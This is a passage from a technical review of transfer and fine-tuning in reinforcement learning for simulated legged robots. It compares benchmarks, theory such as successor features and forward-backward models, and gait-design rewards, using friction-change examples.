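| Ant: normal, reversed actions | 0.80 ± 0.09 | 1.00 ± 0.09 |
| Ant: three legs disabled, then two | 0.88 ± 0.35 | 1.00 ± 1.17 |
| Humanoid: normal, low gravity, heavy torso, light shins | 0.65 ± 0.46 | 1.00 ± 0.29 |

Averaged by body, the fine-tuned copies scored 1.16 on HalfCheetah, 0.97 on Ant and 0.65 on Humanoid. The individual rows don't support the conclusion that fine-tuning gets worse as bodies get more complicated. Ant's average combines one clear gain, two clear losses and a fourth sequence in which the from-scratch runs varied too much for any comparison.

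The Humanoid loss looks severe. The first task in a sequence has no earlier task to learn from, so the other three must account for the whole shortfall. If the first task scored about 1.00, the other three averaged only about 0.53.

But Gaya and colleagues got the opposite result when they fine-tuned a single network through the same Humanoid tasks without saving copies. Measured immediately after each task, before any forgetting, this network was 0.10 above the from-scratch baseline, while the saved copies were 0.35 below it. Saving a copy cannot affect how well a policy has just learned a task, so the two figures should agree. With ten seeds each, chance alone is unlikely to produce such a wide gap. It is therefore uncertain whether transfer on Humanoid is positive or negative.

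The design favours fine-tuning because the researchers searched for the training settings, such as learning rates, that worked best for the fine-tuned copies, and then used those same settings to train the networks from scratch. Trained from scratch on the same low-gravity task, HalfCheetah scored 2,982, 3,599 or 3,932, depending on which sequence's settings it used.

The fine-tuned policies also trained for much longer, reaching 8 million steps by the end of an eight-task sequence, compared with 1 million for a policy trained from scratch. The last four tasks in these sequences repeat the first four, so scores for HalfCheetah and Ant mix transfer to new tasks with a return to old ones. Humanoid has no repeated tasks, which is another reason not to rank the three bodies by their average scores.

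### How the slick-floor tasks came out

Three of these sequences include a floor with 0.4 times the normal friction, and the fine-tuned copies beat training from scratch in all three, scoring 1.25, 1.39 and 1.36. This is some evidence that a policy trained on a normal floor isn't usually a bad starting point for a slippery one.

This evidence is indirect, though, because the published averages cover all eight tasks, and only two of those are on the slick floor. A policy that scored 1.5 on the six other tasks and 0.5 on the two slippery ones would average 1.25. In both HalfCheetah sequences, the robot also reaches the slick floor after several changes to its body, so by then its policy has not been trained only under normal conditions.

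The slick floor was hard even for networks trained from scratch. In the Ant sequence, a new network's average return over three seeds after a million steps was 3,752 on the normal task and 1,596 on the slick one. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, since even the best gait may be slower on a slick floor, and some may be due to too little training. If more training would help, a fine-tuned policy could score higher than the new network at a million steps but lower once the new network had finished learning.

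Dividing by a low baseline also makes gains look large. An extra 500 points adds 0.31 to the score on the slick floor but only 0.13 on the normal one.

### Sequences chosen for bad transfer

Gaya and colleagues chose their task sequences to display particular problems. For each pair of tasks, they first trained a policy on one task, fine-tuned it on the other, and tabulated how much it forgot and how well it transferred. They used three seeds per pair for HalfCheetah. The second HalfCheetah row and the second Ant row come from their "transfer" group of sequences, which they designed so that learning a new task after the previous one would be harder than learning it from scratch.

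The sequences were selected, so their average cannot show how often fine-tuning fails in general. The selection also did not work as planned on HalfCheetah, where the sequence chosen for bad transfer scored 1.39, the best result for fine-tuned copies on any sequence. On Ant, the sequence chosen for bad transfer did score poorly, at 0.83.

Chance could explain some of this reversal. Eleven HalfCheetah tasks make 110 ordered pairs, and with only three seeds per pair, some will look bad by chance. The worst-looking pairs will include many of these unlucky ones, which will tend to do better when repeated. The longer sequence also gives the policy other experience before and after each difficult step. A failed transfer between two tasks, measured a few times, is therefore weak evidence that the first task left out something the second one needs.

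### Old weights used in other ways

Two other methods in the comparison fine-tune with a penalty for moving weights away from their old values. One penalises all weights equally, and the other is elastic weight consolidation. On the HalfCheetah sequence where plain fine-tuning scored 1.39, they scored −0.03 and −0.13. Their low scores came almost entirely from failing to learn new tasks, not from forgetting old ones.

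Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the source task, helped in NetHack, where the agent still needed its old skills. In these locomotion benchmarks, the robot's body and gravity change, and keeping the old gait prevents it from finding a new one. A poor result after fine-tuning with this penalty may be due more to the penalty than to anything missing from the source task.

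Gaya and colleagues' own method, Continual Subspace of Policies, keeps several sets of weights, called anchors, and builds a policy by mixing them:

$$\theta = \alpha_1\theta_1 + \alpha_2\theta_2 + \dots + \alpha_m\theta_m, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

For each new task, the method adds an anchor that starts at the average of the existing ones. It freezes the old anchors and trains the new one, using a new random mixture of all the anchors in each episode. A critic that takes the mixture as an input then estimates which mixture is best. The method keeps the new anchor only if it raises the estimated value by more than a set margin, typically 10%.

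On Humanoid, this method scored 1.76 ± 0.19, against 0.65 for the fine-tuned copies, with the same reward, tasks and number of training steps. A method that starts from those source tasks can therefore avoid whatever held back the fine-tuned copies. The old weights may have contained something useful that plain fine-tuning destroyed. But random mixing also varies the robot's behaviour from one episode to the next, which could have improved exploration even if the old weights were not useful. The comparison does not distinguish between these two explanations.

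However, mixing scored lower than plain fine-tuning on the Ant with reversed actions (0.60 against 0.80) and on the last HalfCheetah sequence (0.69 against 1.01).

A further test suggests that the from-scratch scores were far from the best possible. The researchers tested many mixtures in the simulator instead of relying on the critic, and kept the best for each task. On the HalfCheetah sequence chosen for bad transfer, these scored 3.75, nearly four times the from-scratch result. The search used millions of extra steps, so the comparison is not fair, but it shows that much better policies existed and that a score of 1.39 can be positive transfer and still miss most of the achievable return.

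### A quadruped with 25% more grip

In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged Minitaur robot to walk at 0.3 metres per second. They then changed only the friction of its feet, raising it by 25%, and fine-tuned the policy with the same reward and target speed. Training and fine-tuning each lasted 500,000 steps. The reward has no term for slipping. The printed formula adds the robot's speed error, though it presumably should subtract it.

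Their aim was to reduce falls during fine-tuning. On the source task, they trained a second critic to estimate the discounted chance of a fall:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

$I(s)$ is 1 if the robot has fallen and 0 otherwise. During fine-tuning, the robot samples several possible actions and discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold. With the default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, an action that is sure to lead to a fall in six steps has a risk of 0.12 and is discarded, but if the fall is seven steps away, the risk is 0.08 and the action is allowed. The critic therefore helps the robot avoid immediate falls but does little to steer it away from a gait that will fail later.

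Srinivasan and colleagues report that the method also worked after the change in friction, and show this in learning curves. They give numbers for a companion task that raised the target speed to 0.4 metres per second and left the friction unchanged. With their method, the robot fell in about 5% of cases during fine-tuning on that task, and with an ordinary fine-tuned policy it fell about three times as often.

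This is a mild test of whether missing behaviour makes fine-tuning fail. A gait that held before can't start slipping because the floor has more grip, and a 25% increase is small. The comparisons also include no network trained from scratch on the new floor, so they could not reveal negative transfer even if it occurred. The icy-floor test by Smith and colleagues is closer to the problem but also lacks a network trained from scratch.

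### Reward, fixed dynamics or optimiser

A low score after fine-tuning could have at least three causes. The source reward may have been too narrow, the source environment may never have required the behaviour, or the training method may have failed to use a good starting point. None of these benchmarks varies the three separately.

Each body keeps one reward formula throughout the Brax sequences, so they cannot test whether a narrow reward caused fine-tuning to fail. That test would need a second group of policies trained on the same source floor with a broader reward. The humanoid and Minitaur tests also lack this group. Gaya and colleagues did change the reward in eight other sequences, each with three tasks for a robot arm. Fine-tuned copies averaged 0.65 and policies trained from scratch averaged 0.60, with fine-tuning ahead in six of the eight sequences. However, the arm's source rewards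 differed from its target rewards without being broader, and each sequence had only three seeds.

The effect of fixed source dynamics is almost as hard to judge. Packer and colleagues trained policies on both fixed and varied physics, but they tested them only zero-shot, and their extrapolation score combines the two groups. In the Brax sequences, every policy trains on one version of the physics at a time, so no group starts from a policy trained on many versions at once. Slippery Ant, which changes only the friction, has the same limitation.

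There is better evidence for the training method as a cause. The clearest case is the Ant with reversed actions, where the simulator flips the sign of every torque command. The best policy for the reversed task is therefore the old one with its outputs multiplied by −1. The gait, floor and reward are the same, so careful footing is equally worth learning in both tasks. Even so, the fine-tuned policies scored 0.80, compared with 1.00 for those trained from scratch, with a standard deviation of 0.09 for both.

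In that case, the network had already learned the right movements and had to relearn how to command them, yet a fresh network learned faster. The cause could be narrow exploration, a loss of plasticity or the old weights themselves, but not a stale critic, because the critic was new for every task. A loss of about 20% can therefore occur even when the source reward taught every behaviour the target task needs, so a similar loss on another task is not by itself evidence that a behaviour was missing.

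Return has another weakness as a measure of footing, because a careful gait and a slipping one can earn the same amount. Under the standard Ant reward, a robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second with 0.2 of its maximum torque at all eight joints earns about 2.3 per step before the contact cost. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second with 0.41 of its maximum torque at each joint earns about the same, even though its feet slide. Recording how far each foot slides while it bears weight would distinguish the two gaits.

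## How broad a reward must be for pretrained components to be reusable

The reward can also include the distance a loaded foot slides. How much this helps depends on what else changes between tasks. If only the reward changes and the dynamics stay the same, there is a fairly precise theory of how broad the source rewards must be. That theory doesn't cover changes in friction, where the evidence comes from experiments on separate components: policies, critics, dynamics models, reward models and low-level controllers.

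### Rewards built from features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward at each step as a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_d\phi_d$$

Each feature $\phi_i$ measures something about the step, such as forward speed or how far a loaded foot slides. The weight $w_i$ sets how much the task rewards or penalises that feature. The tasks share their features and dynamics, so they differ only in their weights.

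Because the weights are the same at every step, they can move outside the discounted sum that defines an action's value:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0}\gamma^k \phi_{i,\,t+k}\Big] = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,\psi_i^\pi(s,a)$$

The quantities $\psi_i^\pi$, called successor features, are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. They depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the weights, so an agent that has learned them for a gait can calculate the gait's value under any new weights without further practice.

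An agent can learn successor features the way it learns a critic, because each total equals the feature at this step plus the discounted total from the next one. If a new task's weights are unknown, the agent can estimate them by regressing observed rewards on the features, which is usually much easier than learning a gait.

### Two gaits and a slip penalty

Suppose a robot can use two gaits on a floor with some slippery areas. Gait A is faster but slips more, with discounted totals of 10 for speed and 6 for slip. Gait B has totals of 7 and 1. The table shows each gait's value for different weights on slip, with the weight on speed fixed at 1.

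| Weight on slip | Value of gait A | Value of gait B | Better gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | A |
| −0.3 | 8.2 | 6.7 | A |
| −0.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | tie |
| −1 | 4 | 6 | B |

A reward for speed alone selects gait A. If the target task weights speed at 1 and slipping at −1, gait A is worth 4 and gait B is worth 6. Training selects gait B only if the source reward's weight on slipping is below −0.6. That weight doesn't have to match the target's, since −0.7 and −5 both select gait B. But a weight of −0.3 selects gait A, so a source reward can penalize slipping and still teach the robot to slip.

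### Choosing between stored policies

An agent may have several stored policies from different source tasks. Barreto and colleagues combine them with generalised policy improvement, which takes whichever action any stored policy rates highest:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a\; \max_i\; Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

If the values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state, and it can be better than all of them. For example, if a wet patch always lies in the same place and the robot observes its own position, the combined policy can run with gait A on the dry part and switch to gait B at the patch.

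If the stored values may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Even with exact values, the guarantee depends on which gaits are in the library. A robot that has stored only gait A is guaranteed a value of at least 4 on the target. It may do somewhat better, because it can choose a gentler action wherever the calculation shows that this would help. But the calculation values each action as if the robot will return to gait A afterwards, so the robot can miss a gait that is better only over several strides.

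### Distance from the nearest source task

A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one. For a target with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and source tasks with weights $\mathbf{w}_j$, if the agent has learned the best policy for each source task, then

$$Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_j\rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

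where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest length of the feature vector at any step. The possible loss grows in proportion to the distance between the target's weights and the nearest source weights.

The two gaits show how loose this limit can be. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, gait A's totals correspond to per-step averages of 1 for speed and 0.6 for slip, so $\phi_{\max}$ must be at least 1.17. The table uses that value, exact totals and a target of (1, −1). It assumes the agent stores only the best gait for one source task and uses it throughout.

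| Source weight on slip | Distance from target | Largest loss the bound allows | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 23.3 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 11.7 | 2 |
| −0.7 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound shrinks steadily as the source weight moves closer to the target, but the actual loss stays at 2 until the source weight reaches −0.6, where the best gait changes and the loss drops to 0. So moving the source weight from 0 to −0.5 halves the bound without improving the robot's behaviour.

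Barreto and colleagues note that if the source tasks cover the possible weights closely enough, they guarantee good performance on every target. If slip weights range from 0 to −2, ten sources at −0.1, −0.3, ..., −1.9 put every target within 0.1 of a source. A second feature with the same range and spacing, such as torso tilt, raises the number of sources to 100, and a third raises it to 1,000. Fewer sources are enough if only a few gaits are best for any of the weights. In the two-gait example, two sources are enough if one lies on each side of −0.6.

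In one test, a simulated two-joint arm trained to reach four targets also improved at reaching eight others. The features were the arm's distances from all 12 targets, so they could already express the reward of every test task. This is good evidence that an agent can reuse policies when it already has the features it needs, but it doesn't show that an agent would discover a feature its source tasks never used.

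### When slip is not a feature

If speed is the only feature, the successor features are 10 for gait A and 7 for gait B, and no weight on speed can represent a preference for less slipping. A negative weight would rank gait B above gait A, but only because B is slower, and it would rank standing still above both.

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extend the bound to rewards like this, which no weighting of the features can reproduce:

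$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\lVert r - r_i\rVert_\infty + \min_j \lVert r_i - r_j\rVert_\infty + \epsilon\Big)$$

Here $r$ is the true target reward, $r_i$ is an approximation built from the features, $r_j$ are the source rewards, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference at any single step. Suppose two steps have the same speed, but the foot slides by 1 in only one of them. The target reward then differs by 1, while any reward based on speed alone gives both steps the same score, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, that error alone allows a loss of 10, which is more than gait B is worth, so the guarantee is useless here.

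The same paper shows that source rewards can themselves serve as features, so the agent needs no separate list of features. Its successor features are the values of each stored policy under each source reward. The agent can reuse these values for a target task if some weighted sum of the source rewards is close to the target reward.

This makes it possible to have the right features without the right behaviour. Suppose one source task rewards speed, and another rewards speed minus 0.3 times slip. Both select gait A. Yet the two rewards together can express the target exactly:

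$$\text{speed} - \text{slip} = -2.33\,(\text{speed}) + 3.33\,(\text{speed} - 0.3\,\text{slip})$$

The agent can correctly calculate that gait A is worth 4 on the target, but it has no careful gait to use instead. Source rewards must therefore include enough features to evaluate the target, and their weights must vary enough to make the needed behaviour the best choice in at least one source task.

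### When friction changes the totals

Both bounds assume that the source and target tasks have the same dynamics. Successor features are the feature totals that a gait produces on a particular floor, so changing the friction changes them even if the reward stays the same.

Suppose source training takes place on a dry floor where feet never slip. Gait A then totals 10 for speed and 0 for slip, and gait B totals 7 and 0. With a weight of 1 on speed, gait A earns a reward of 10 and gait B earns 7 whatever the weight on slip, because the reward's term for the missing behaviour is always zero.

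On a wet floor, the totals might become (5, 8) for gait A and (7, 1) for gait B. Gait B is now better even for speed alone, but gait A's stored speed total is still 10. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, this error of 5 weakens the guarantee for generalised policy improvement by 100.

A robot that has both gaits can correct this by running each on the wet floor and measuring the totals again. Generalised policy improvement works with any set of policies, so it will then choose gait B. This is much easier than learning a careful gait from scratch, but some source task must already have selected gait B. A dry-floor penalty on torque or hard contact might select it by accident, and designers of real robots often add such terms for other reasons.

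### One model for many rewards

Forward-backward models don't need hand-chosen features. They learn from recorded movements without rewards, and can then produce a policy for a new reward without further training. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to these models when the dynamics vary.

The model estimates how much discounted time a policy will spend in each future state $s^+$. It expresses this as the product of two learned vectors, multiplied by $\rho(s^+)$, which is how common the state is in the data:

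$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+)\,\rho(s^+)$$

The backward network $B$ describes the future state. The forward network $F$ describes where an action leads under a policy labelled by the vector $z$. Multiplying each state's reward by the time spent there, and adding up over states, gives the value of the action:

$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z, \qquad z = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big]$$

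The agent adapts to a new reward by averaging $r(s)B(s)$ over its recorded states to get $z$, then picking the action with the highest $F^\top z$. The outputs of $B$ are learned features and $F$ gives their discounted totals, so the model can handle any reward in the span of those features. A reward for careful footing is in that span only if the recorded states show when a foot is sliding and $B$ preserves that information.

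Broad rewards cannot make up for narrow data. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) removed every leftward movement from the data for a simulated maze. An ordinary forward-backward model overestimated the value of the missing movements and failed to reach either of two goals. A version that lowered those estimates reached both, because the remaining data contained usable routes. Lowering the estimates would not help if the only way to cross a wet floor were a step that the data never includes.

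Jeen also fine-tuned models that had been pretrained on a small set of random movements. After 250,000 learning steps on a larger, more exploratory set, they did no better than models trained on that set from scratch. When the models instead collected new experience, none of the methods consistently improved on their pretrained performance after 250,000 steps. Pretraining used no task reward, so a narrow source reward cannot explain these results.

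### Why mixed floors interfere

A standard forward-backward model receives no information about which environment it is in. If its data comes from several environments that look alike, it averages their futures.

Suppose half the data comes from dry floors and half from wet ones. Gait A is worth 10 on dry floors and 2 on wet ones, while gait B is worth 7 on both. Gait A averages 6 and gait B averages 7, so the model always chooses gait B and gets 3 less than gait A would on every dry floor. If dry floors make up 80% of the data, the averages become 8.4 and 7. The model then always chooses gait A and gets 5 less than gait B would on every wet floor. In both cases, the model cannot match its gait to the floor it is on, even though it was trained on both kinds.

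Averaging can also produce a policy that is bad everywhere. Bobrin and colleagues show this with rooms whose doors move between episodes. A model trained on a single layout learned to head for the open door. Training on a mixture of layouts made the policy directions that had pointed to different doors overlap, and the policy was poor even for layouts in the training data.

They also prove a bound on the average loss under new dynamics, provided the training data covers the starting states and actions of the test:

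$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{3R}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\varepsilon_k^{*} + \Delta_{\text{est}}\big)$$

$R$ is the largest possible reward, $\varepsilon_k^{*}$ is the worst error the model must make to fit $k$ environments at once, and $\Delta_{\text{est}}$ is the error from having limited data. Adding environments cannot reduce $\varepsilon_k^{*}$, but the extra data can reduce $\Delta_{\text{est}}$. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether more variety will help or hurt.

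### Inferring the dynamics

Bobrin and colleagues' remedy, Belief-FB, adds a network that infers the current dynamics. Before the task begins, the agent moves at random and records a short series of states and actions. A transformer summarises these, in any order, as a vector $h$. The forward network receives both $h$ and $z$, so it can predict different futures for the same action on different floors. Giving $h$ to the backward network as well worsened performance.

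A second version, Rotation-FB, also changes how the model samples $z$ during training, drawing it from directions close to $h$ rather than from all directions equally, as an ordinary forward-backward model does. This gives each kind of dynamics its own region and reduces the overlap between policies.

The tests covered unfamiliar room layouts, an Ant in winds from new directions, and Scene, a simulated robot-arm environment. Scene is the closest test to a slippery floor, because friction ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 in training and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the test. The "Known environment label" model receives the exact identity of each training environment. Contextual-FB is an earlier method for adapting to changed dynamics.

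| Method | Ant, familiar winds | Ant, new winds | Scene, familiar friction | Scene, lower friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forward-backward | 390 | 250 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Contextual-FB | 450 | 350 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Known environment label | 780 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 680 | 550 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 740 | 640 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

At friction levels below the training range, Belief-FB more than doubled the ordinary model's score. It beat Contextual-FB by only 0.05, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.07, so most of that improvement does not depend on Belief-FB's particular encoder. Rotation-FB scored higher than both.

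The model with exact labels performed best on familiar dynamics and worst on new ones. A label identifies the agent's training environment but doesn't show how similar a new environment is to it. The learned summaries contain this information. In the Ant experiment, they formed a circle that matched the direction of the wind, including directions missing from training, so the model could treat a new wind direction as lying between two familiar ones.

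The encoder needs enough evidence. In the room and maze experiments, performance was poor when the recorded series was shorter than a full 100-step episode, but extending it beyond a full episode did not help. Training on more varied layouts helped up to about 25 layouts, after which the gain was below 3%. On a slippery floor, random movements might never put enough force on a foot to show how much it grips. Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that random exploration could fail in more complex environments.

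### What each component depends on

The components of a pretrained agent depend on different parts of the source task, so a change that ruins one component may leave another intact.

| Component | What it depends on | New reward, same floor | Same reward, new friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | reward and dynamics | may pursue the wrong goal | may slip |
| Critic | reward, dynamics and the policy it evaluates | values become wrong | values become wrong |
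| Successor features | features, dynamics and policy | remain correct | totals become wrong |
| Dynamics model | dynamics | remains correct where it has data | needs new data |
| Reward model | reward | needs replacing | can remain correct if it scores states |
| Low-level controller | dynamics and its own training reward | works if its movements suit the new goal | may slip |

A component that remains correct doesn't necessarily save much training. For example, a reward model can remain correct when the floor changes, but it doesn't contain a gait, so the robot still has to learn one.

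### Separating dynamics from reward

Zhang and colleagues built an agent whose parts they could transfer separately. One module learns an encoder, which turns observations into a compact representation. It also learns a forward model, which predicts the next state, and an inverse model, which infers the action that connected two states. The researchers trained this module on 100,000 steps of random movement without any reward, then froze the encoder and trained a policy and critic on top of it.

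For a new reward, they kept the module and retrained the policy and critic. When the dynamics changed, making the body denser and its joints stiffer to move, they kept the encoder and retrained the forward and inverse models. They compared this with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm, either fine-tuned from the original task or trained from scratch. Higher scores are better in the dynamics column. In the other two columns, the task was to make the original reward as negative as possible, so lower scores are better.

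| Body and method | Reward negated | Dynamics changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, separate modules | −86.3 | 66.9 | −65 |
| Swimmer, fine-tuned A3C | 0.6 | 50.9 | −5.1 |
| Swimmer, A3C from scratch | −4.6 | 48.8 | −4.9 |
| Ant, separate modules | −908 | 793 | −366 |
| Ant, fine-tuned A3C | −11.8 | 50 | −50.8 |
| Ant, A3C from scratch | 2.2 | 35.2 | −3.5 |

The separate modules scored higher in every comparison, but transfer may explain only part of the difference. On the unchanged Ant, the modular agent scored 508 and A3C scored 24.3, so the baseline was weak before anything changed. The transfer tests also lack a modular agent with an encoder trained on the altered body, which would have shown how much the old encoder helped.

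The negated reward is also a poor test of walking backwards. Negating it turns the penalties for torque and contact into bonuses, so an Ant can score well by thrashing as hard as it can. The dynamics column doesn't have this problem.

Predicting movement seemed to make the representation useful. On the unchanged Ant, the score fell from 508 to 281 without the forward model, to 80.5 without the inverse model, and to 37.5 without either. This suggests that source training can produce a reusable representation without a task reward, although random movement contains few examples of slipping at running speed.

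### Reusing a dynamics model or a reward model

A pretrained dynamics model can do harm if the target task has different dynamics. Sasso, Sabatelli and Wiering (2022) tested this in *Multi-Source Transfer Learning for Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* with Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment from camera images and trains its policy inside that model. Each target task had four source tasks, which included both walking bodies and pendulums.

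One method copied the image encoder and the dynamics model, except for the weights connected to actions, and trained the policy from scratch. For the last layers of the reward model and critic, it added one fifth of each source weight's value to a new random weight, because copying those layers in full had harmed learning. The other method shared a frozen encoder and gave the new reward model the predictions of four source reward models as extra inputs, but did not copy a dynamics model. The table gives average returns over the first million steps, from nine runs.

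| Target body | Dynamics model copied | Reward predictions added | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,490 | 1,882 | 1,199 |
| Hopper | 3,430 | 4,025 | 2,076 |
| Walker2D | 1,637 | 847 | 676 |
| Ant | 681 | 1,147 | 1,148 |

Copying the dynamics model helped on three bodies and hurt on Ant. Sasso and colleagues attribute the harm to Ant moving very differently from the source bodies, which fits the normal result they got when they didn't copy the dynamics model. But the two methods differ in several ways, and returns varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation on Ant of 591 with the copied model and 408 from scratch.

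A learned reward can remain useful when a robot's body changes and its old gait stops working. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) inferred a reward from recordings of a four-legged Ant running forward. They then disabled and shrank two of its legs and used the inferred reward to train a new policy. The new policy scored 141.1, while a policy copied directly from the original Ant scored −29.9.

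The inferred reward scores states instead of actions, which helps it remain useful after the change. If it scored actions, it could give high scores to torques that worked with four healthy legs. Ni and colleagues prove that their method can recover the true reward, up to a constant, when that reward depends only on the state. The proof does not cover a reward that also penalises torque, as the standard Ant reward does.

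Training with the true reward gave a score of 315.5, more than twice the score from the inferred reward. The recordings came from a healthy Ant, so they probably contained little information about how to score a damaged Ant's postures. A reward inferred from running on a dry floor could have the same weakness on ice. A designer who wrote the reward and still has the formula doesn't need to infer it.

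### Reusing walking as a low-level skill

A source reward doesn't have to describe the target task if it teaches a skill that the target task uses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives*, Goyal, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) used a reward for motion to train an Ant to walk in an open space. They then made four copies of the policy, called primitives, and fine-tuned them together in a maze where the goal changed between episodes.

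Training penalises each primitive for the information it uses from the current state. The primitive that uses the most information controls the Ant and receives the largest share of the reward. A primitive therefore does better by using information only in states where it can act well, which encourages the four primitives to specialise.

The Ant reached its goal in 68% of attempts with three possible goals and 40% with ten. A single PPO policy succeeded in 11% and 4% of attempts, respectively. A method that used the same pretraining but learned a central controller to choose between primitives succeeded in 21% and 11%.

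The four copies were identical at the start of fine-tuning, so any specialisation came from the maze, not the source reward. One reward for motion was enough to teach walking, and how the agent reused it made a large difference to the result. But the maze had the same floor physics as the open space. On ice, all four copies would start with the same gait and could all slip in the same way.

### From two source tasks to 112

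Few experiments vary the breadth of source training while keeping the method the same. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated robot arm. They froze a pretrained policy and trained a second network, an editor, to adjust its actions. The reward was 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. They then tested the editor, without further training, on 18 tasks it had not practised.

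They compared each episode with a matching one in which the original policy acted alone. An episode counts as rescued if only the edited policy succeeded and as harmed if only the original did. These are the results for an editor with a fixed limit on the size of its corrections:

| Source tasks | Episodes rescued | Episodes harmed | Change in success, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 22.8% | −22 |
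| 16 | 15.8% | 16.5% | −1 |
| 112 | 36.8% | 10.2% | +27 |

The editor trained on two tasks succeeded 93.5% of the time on those tasks but 1% of the time on the new ones, where the original policy succeeded 23.3% of the time. The failure was therefore not detectable from performance on the source tasks. The editor trained on 16 tasks broke about as many episodes as it fixed. Longer training is unlikely to explain the gain from 112 tasks, since that editor had already reached 44.2% on the new tasks after about a tenth of its updates.

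Much of what the editor learned was simple. When Huang and colleagues replaced its corrections with a single fixed pattern, averaged over source tasks, success fell by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Part of this correction may have made up for a handicap in the experiment, where the original policy carried out five actions between observations instead of its usual eight. With eight, it succeeded 41.2% of the time.

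Two other editors had a penalty for large corrections instead of a fixed limit, and their corrections depended more on the situation. After training on 112 other tasks, they reached 57.6% and 53.7% on the new tasks. Replacing their corrections with a fixed average lowered those scores by 18 and 12 points. When trained on only two tasks, they also did worse than the original policy.

The original policy had already trained on all of the new tasks, so they were new only to the editor. Broad source training taught the editor to fix the policy's attempts at familiar tasks, which is easier than producing a behaviour that no part of the agent has learned.

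## Reward terms and training objectives that teach several ways of moving

Fine-tuning is easier if the robot already has the behaviour the target task needs, so some researchers change source training to teach that behaviour. They add reward terms for particular ways of moving, reward the robot for learning several different solutions, or adjust the source reward to reflect the target's physics.

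### A reward with eight gait settings

For *Walk These Ways*, Margolis and Agrawal trained a single policy for the four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, in simulation and only on flat ground. The policy's inputs include a target velocity (forward, sideways and turning) and eight numbers that specify how to walk.

| Setting | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Three timing offsets between pairs of feet | trot, pace, bound or pronk (all four feet together) |
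| Stepping frequency | 1.5 to 4 steps per second for each foot |
| Body height | 10 to 45 cm |
| Body pitch | about 23 degrees either way |
| Stance width | 5 to 45 cm |
| Height of the foot swing | 3 to 25 cm |

The reward has three groups of terms. The task terms reward the robot for matching the target velocity. The fixed auxiliary terms penalise foot slip, large torques, jerky actions and similar faults in every gait. The third group penalises departures from the eight settings. One of its terms penalises horizontal foot movement during the half of each cycle when that foot should be on the ground.

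Slipping therefore reduces the robot's reward in two ways. The fixed penalty is 0.0008 times the foot's squared speed, while the term for keeping a grounded foot stationary has a weight of 0.08. Much of the pressure against slipping may come from this second term, which was designed to enforce the gait's rhythm.

Margolis and Agrawal multiply the task reward by a factor that shrinks as the penalties grow:

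$$r = r_{\text{task}}\, \exp(c\, r_{\text{aux}})$$

Suppose the task reward is 1 and the penalties total −1.5. Adding them gives −0.5 per step, so the robot would do better to fall over and end the episode. With $c = 1$, multiplying gives 0.22, so the robot still benefits from staying upright.

The paper sets $c$ to 0.02. With the listed weights, a foot sliding at 1 metre per second would lower the reward by only 0.0016%, which is too little to matter. Dividing the penalties by 0.02 would make the reduction about 4%, so the intended formula probably divides by $c$.

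### Why quicker steps may grip better

In a demonstration by Margolis and Agrawal, the robot could sprint on slippery ground only with a high stepping frequency. They give no measurements or explanation for this.

Geometry suggests that quicker steps need less friction at the same speed, because each foot stays closer to the point below the hip. At 2 metres per second and two steps per second, the body travels 0.5 metres while each foot is on the ground, so the foot lands 0.25 metres ahead of the hip and lifts off 0.25 metres behind it. If the hip is 0.3 metres high and the force acts along the line between foot and hip, the horizontal force peaks at 0.25/0.3, or 0.83, of the vertical load. At four steps per second, the distances halve and the ratio peaks at 0.42. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the feet would slip at two steps per second but not at four.

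In simulation, a trot at two steps per second was also worse at reaching high speeds on ordinary flat ground, so grip may not be the whole explanation.

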